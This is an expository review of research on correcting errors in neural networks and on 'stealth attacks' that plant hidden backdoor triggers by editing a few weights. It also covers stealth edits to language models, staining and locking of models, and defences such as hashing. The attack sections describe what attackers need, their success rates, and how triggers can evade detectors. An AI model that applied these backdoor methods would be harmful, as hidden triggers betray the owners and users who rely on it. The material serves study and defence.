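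*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that a perfect test score does not guarantee stability. The paper constructs families of data distributions for which a network can classify every training and test example correctly and still be unstable on nearly half of them. With 10,000 examples, its formula gives a probability above 99.9% that at least 4,800 are unstable. A robust network with the same architecture and an equally perfect score also exists, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. Training that only minimises errors on examples cannot distinguish between the two.

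In these constructions the data sit on the unstable network's boundary, so almost any small random change flips the answer and a noise test would expose the fault at once. The last part of the theorem describes a fault that is harder to detect. For some distributions, a network is robust on every example the owner has but fails under tiny changes to some future inputs, and the owner would need a number of examples exponential in the dimension to rule this out. However, a fault too rare for a large test set to catch will also be rare in ordinary use, because the same probability determines how often it appears in both. It therefore matters mainly when the system handles far more cases than the test set contained, or when someone deliberately searches for the fault.

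The theorem proves that such distributions exist, in "uncountably large" families, but not that real data follow them. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training could address the instability, but said it might require an overwhelming amount of computation in high dimension. They concluded that methods of continuous correction are needed, and cited Gorban's work on correctors.

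### Altered systems

The one input on which a stealth attack changes the system's answer is called the trigger. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban assumed that the owner keeps a secret validation set of M examples, whose feature vectors all lie in a ball of radius 1, and that the trigger's feature vector is a random point in the same ball. They proved that a change to a single node of the network then succeeds with a probability of at least

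1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ,

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how clearly the trigger must stand apart from the validation examples. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches 1 − M/2ⁿ. For 10,000 validation examples this limit is negative in 10 dimensions, so it guarantees nothing, but in 30 dimensions it is above 0.9999. An owner would need over a billion examples to make it empty in 30 dimensions, and even then an attack might succeed.

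This is Theorem 1 for an evenly spread x, with the trigger in place of the error and the validation set in place of the correct cases. Because the bound holds for any set of stored points, the owner can't escape it by choosing the validation examples cleverly or keeping them secret. The randomness assumption also fits an attacker better than an engineer, because an attacker can pick a point at random, provided that some real input produces it, while an engineer can't choose where errors occur.

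*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) showed that these attacks can succeed without high dimension. If the attacker can find inputs that map closely enough to chosen points in the feature space, the probability of success can be made as close to 1 as desired in any fixed dimension. With 10,000 examples in 10 dimensions, the earlier bound gives no guarantee, while the new lower bound on the probability of success can exceed 0.9999. Intuitively, a flat boundary can separate a point on the edge of a ball from almost all of the ball, even in two dimensions. However, the required changes to the system's parameters grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, and high dimension allows smaller changes.

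The bound is sensitive to precision. With 200 dimensions and 2,500 validation examples, for instance, it falls from 0.956 to 0.105 as the permitted miss grows from 1% to 5% of the intended distance, and it guarantees nothing at 10%. Tyukin and colleagues proved another bound, for validation examples that are themselves random and not too densely clustered, that still guarantees a probability of 0.886 at 10%.

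The attacker needs a lot of access. The 2021 paper assumes someone who can edit the system's code or parameters and knows roughly the size of the validation set and the spread of its feature vectors. This could be a disgruntled developer, a company that trains models for others, or someone who shares altered models publicly. The attacker does not need to see the validation set or retrain the system.

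The team tested the attacks on two small image networks. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 validation images, 13 of 20 attempts succeeded. In the other seven, the change affected at least one validation image. The network computed 128 features, but only about nine were non-zero for a typical image. The 2020 bound gives no guarantee for 1,000 examples in nine dimensions, but the attacks often worked anyway. With only 20 attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 41% and 85%.

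On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 17 of 20 attempts succeeded when the network's size had to stay the same, and all 20 succeeded when the attacker could add to the network. The latter figure fell to 10 after the team reduced the number of feature dimensions, then returned to 20 when they let the trigger's features lie twice as far from those of the picture it imitated. The MNIST triggers looked different from the originals, while those for CIFAR-10 looked very similar. The experiments treated pixel values as real numbers, although image files usually store whole numbers, and the team did not test what difference this makes.

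Tyukin and colleagues suggested four defences. One is hashing, which computes a short code from the system's files that changes if anyone alters them. Hashing works in any dimension, but only if the owner obtained the code before the attack, so it gives no protection against a developer who tampers with the system before release. The owner can also make triggers harder to compute, though Tyukin and colleagues warn that attackers have often overcome such obstacles.

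The remaining two defences are to use deeper networks with narrower layers and to prune nodes that contribute little. Both reduce the dimension of the feature space, but correction also depends on that dimension. The MNIST tests suggest that reducing it makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker who could accept a less convincing trigger recovered the full success rate.

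## Whether the two claims fit together

A correction and a stealth attack are the same kind of change, since each alters what a system does on a narrow set of inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. They differ in who makes the change and why, but the separation theorems don't depend on either.

Gorban's two claims are nevertheless consistent, because they concern different errors. In his sense, an error is correctable once somebody has found it, while the inevitable errors include those that nobody has found yet. An owner could repair every error as soon as it was found and still be running a system that contains others. Being able to repair errors therefore doesn't make the system safe. How useful repair is depends on how much harm an error does before anyone notices it, and on whether the owner can stop other people from making their own changes to the system.

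### One method for repairs and attacks

In *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, including Gorban and Tyukin, used the same method to correct a language model's mistakes and to insert an attacker's answers. The method is meant to change the model's answer to one chosen prompt without retraining the model or affecting its other answers. It rewrites a few weights in one block of the network, or adds a small extra block. One artificial neuron responds only when the model's internal representation of a prompt is very close to that of the chosen prompt, and its response steers the model to the new answer. The method needs none of the model's training data.

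One measure of intrinsic dimension predicts how well both uses work. Like the measure that Gorban's group proposed in 2018, it counts how often one random point fails to separate from another:

n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P[(x − y, y) ≥ δ],

where x and y are the feature vectors of two random prompts and δ depends on how close a match the detector requires. For points spread evenly in a ball, n(0) is exactly the dimension of the ball. Sutton and colleagues proved that a random prompt sets off a given detector with a probability of at most

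2^(−(1 + n)/2).

The exponent contains a half because the proof compares pairs of prompts. If a share q of all prompts sets off the detector, two random prompts both do so with probability q². When that happens, both lie close to the target and therefore to each other, which counts as a failure to separate. So q² can't exceed the probability inside the logarithm. The bound on q is about 1 in 1,000 with n = 19 and about 1 in a million with n = 39.

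For repairs, this theorem has an advantage over Theorem 1, which requires the error to be random. Here the faulty prompt can be any prompt, and only the other prompts have to be random. A companion theorem for attackers holds the test prompt fixed and makes the trigger random. The formula is the same, but n now describes the attacker's possible triggers, and the attacker can choose a set of triggers for which n is high.

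The team tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, with 1,000 single edits from each of two collections of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the collection set off the detector. Edits in early layers were less selective, as expected from the low intrinsic dimension there. An extra block held up to 4,000 corrections at once with very few false alarms, except in the early layers of Mamba, where detectors more often responded to one another's prompts. Attacks that used misspelled prompts, or prompts with an unrelated sentence in front, were similarly selective.

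These tests show that the method can replace an answer, which is not quite the same as making a model more truthful. The team counted the model's original answer as a hallucination whenever it differed from the dataset's expected answer, even if it was true. Each edit also targets a single prompt, which helps an attacker but limits a repair. In the attack tests, a detector for one misspelling of a prompt seldom responded to other misspellings of it, so a user who mistypes a corrected question may well get the old wrong answer.

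Some other editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, change a model's factual associations more broadly. Sutton and colleagues objected that every edit of that type disturbs the model's representation of every input, and cited Gu and colleagues' *Model editing can hurt general abilities of large language models* (2024) in support. Sutton and colleagues' own guarantee covers only a model whose other weights stay fixed. If the owner later fine-tunes the model, the representation of a corrected prompt may drift away from its detector, and the theorem does not ensure that the repair survives.

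### Telling the owner's edits from an attacker's

The same geometry applies to an owner and an attacker, but ordinary computer security can distinguish them. This is the best reply to the objection that if a system is easy to correct, it is also easy to attack. An owner can restrict who may change the system and compute a new hash after each approved correction. If someone else later changes the system, its hash will no longer match. Tyukin and colleagues suggested doing such checks while the system runs, so the owner would not have to wait for an audit.

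It works less well if corrections are frequent. A system that receives a new corrector every week needs people or software with standing permission to alter it, and each of them is a possible attacker. Keeping the corrections in a separate block reduces this risk, because an owner could freeze and hash the original network and inspect only the additions. In the extra block of the 2024 paper, each edit has its own row in one matrix and its own column in another, so the owner could also delete any single edit.

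*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), again with Gorban and Tyukin as co-authors, describes how the same kind of edit can protect model owners. A stain is a detector neuron that responds strongly only to a secret trigger image, so an owner can test a suspicious copy by checking whether it reacts to the trigger. A lock adds a component that spoils the model's output unless the user inserts a small secret patch in the corner of each image. Neither requires training data, and an owner can give every customer a differently marked copy.

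The team stained four standard image models and tested 40 or 50 random detectors in each layer. No ordinary image set off a detector as strongly as that detector's trigger did. Locks needed more careful placement because the dimension near the start of a network can be too low for a reliable detector, while near the end the patch has to be so large that it can damage performance.

The owner can also use test data to compute an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, using the same inequality as the 2024 guarantees for correctors. If 2,000 independent test inputs cause no false alarms, the bound is about 4.3%. That is a weak guarantee for one mark, although the measured rates were far lower.

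The method also makes ownership easier to fake. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that a thief can now add a stain to a stolen model and claim to have built it. This threat had seemed minor when stains had to be added during training. An owner could deposit the trigger with a third party before releasing the model, but the outcome of a dispute would then depend largely on the dated record of that deposit.

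### Lowering the dimension

Narrower layers and pruning, two of the defences against stealth attacks, may also weaken correction that takes little computation, because it relies on high dimension. In the theorem for language models, when the intrinsic dimension n falls from 39 to 19, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises about a thousandfold for both the engineer's detectors and the attacker's.

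*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) presents both ideas without discussing this conflict. Higham, a mathematician at Edinburgh who co-wrote the stealth attack papers, observed that a theorem about inevitable vulnerability holds only under its assumptions, so if a designer makes one of them false, the theorem no longer applies. For theorems about high dimension, Higham suggested estimating the intrinsic dimension and reducing it if necessary. A few lines later, Higham noted that concentration of measure can also motivate quick fixes for expensive systems once someone has identified a small number of errors, and cited Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin.

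The conflict is weaker if one distinguishes the width of a layer from the intrinsic dimension of the data in it. The staining paper gives a bound on the probability that a randomly chosen detector responds to an ordinary image. For a wide layer it is approximately

V / (d(Δ − |μ|)²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the layer, V the total variance of the data's feature vectors, μ their mean and Δ the response that counts as a detection. The bound is lowest when the layer is wide and the data vary little. In such a layer a random detector mostly points in directions that ordinary images hardly use, and the owner then searches for an artificial image that sets it off. Sutton and colleagues remarked that their guarantees also apply to stealth attacks.

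An engineer correcting a real error can't use those empty directions, because the error comes from an ordinary input, which lies among the data. Reducing the data's dimension while leaving the layer wide would therefore harm correction and do little against attacks on image models. Removing the empty directions should make triggers harder to find without much harm to correction. This is a more promising defence than reducing dimension indiscriminately, but it may not be enough, since the 2021 attacks often succeeded even in low dimension.

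The distinction helps less with language models. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a prompt smoothly until it points in an empty direction. The attacker has to rely on the spread of features that real prompts produce, and corrections rely on the same spread.

### Whether real data have the required dimension

Outside researchers raised a more basic doubt in 2019, when *Physics of Life Reviews* published nine comments on *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018). In that article, Gorban, Valeri Makarov and Tyukin applied the separation theorems to small groups of neurons. The comments appeared a year before the claim about attacks, so they address only separation and the analogy with the brain.

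In their 2019 reply, *Symphony of high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin noted Kůrková's point that many classical results on concentration assume evenly spread or independent data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told Gorban privately that real distributions are "extremely non-random". Gorban and colleagues agreed that the gap between theory and practice was a problem, but answered that their newer theorems needed neither assumption as long as the data had no dense clumps. If the data did have clumps, they proposed to extract the dense part, describe it with nonlinear methods and use Fisher's rule on the rest.

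That answers the mathematical objection, but it leaves an engineer without a simple corrector for errors in the dense part, where many of them may occur. The group's 2021 theorems on clusters later covered some of these cases.

Kreiman's comment pointed to the many low-dimensional models in neuroscience that explain much of behaviour. The three authors replied that such models are themselves mostly products of concentration, but conceded that the brain "can turn out to be a small dimensional world after all". If the features of AI systems also turned out to be low-dimensional, there would be much less support for the claim that errors are easy to correct and for the geometric explanation of attacks.

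Van Leeuwen objected that the brain, unlike legacy software, constantly updates itself. The authors accepted that neuroscience needed a new conceptual basis but argued that simple models were still useful. The objection does little to weaken the case for correctors, because Gorban designed them for systems that do not update themselves.

### Correctors that fail

A corrector is a classifier, so by Gorban's premise it will sometimes be wrong. It can miss the error it was built to catch or interfere with a correct decision. As with any other classifier, an attacker can also try to alter an input so that it crosses the corrector's decision boundary.

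In Gorban's defence, a corrector's two kinds of error are not equally harmful. A corrector that misses an error leaves the system as it was before the correction. Only a false alarm does new harm, and the owner can limit that harm by bounding the rate of false alarms. For the language model edits, adding up the bounds for the individual detectors gives a limit for all of them together. With n = 39, at most 0.4% of random prompts would set off any of 4,000 detectors. With n = 19, the sum passes 100% after 1,024 edits, so there is no guarantee beyond that. Errors in correctors therefore need not grow uncontrollably, but the dimension n limits how many corrections an owner can add while keeping a guarantee.

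These limits apply to random prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. Someone who knows which errors an owner has patched could look for a slight variation that evades the detector and brings the old error back.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

Correction begins after someone has found an error. For a misspelled name or a false alarm in a shop, this delay hardly matters. If a single failure can kill people, the correction comes too late for them. Gorban's approach still has some value in such cases, because one report can lead to a correction in every copy of the system. Engineers may also find some failures in simulation or from near misses, but neither covers a failure that nobody anticipated.

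A system that declines to answer when it is unsure can avoid errors that no one has yet identified. The group's 2024 correctors abstain in this way, and abstention is also central to a separate line of work on language models. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved lower bounds on how often a language model with good predictions must produce falsehoods. The stealth edits paper cited this result as evidence that hallucinations may be inevitable in a fixed model.

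In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, again including Vempala, narrowed the conclusion to base models, which have learned only to imitate the distribution of text. They compared generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. A base model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

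This proves part of Gorban's premise, which his own papers did not do. But the premise is too broad. Kalai and colleagues described a system that answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never gives a false answer, so "all AI systems sometimes make errors" is untrue unless a refusal counts as an error. Such a system is of little use, though, and one that answers a wider range of questions has to estimate when its answer is likely to be wrong.

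In a comparison of two of its models, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported how this worked on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and nearly as many right ones. Even so, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

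Kalai and colleagues attributed much of the remaining guessing to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess could never score worse than a refusal. They proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for mistakes accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises a model's score on average only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

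Abstention does not protect against a stealth attack, because the attacker chooses the answer and can make it a confident one. Abstention also requires a safe alternative to answering. A medical system can refer a doubtful scan to a doctor, but an aircraft's control system can't stop during a landing.
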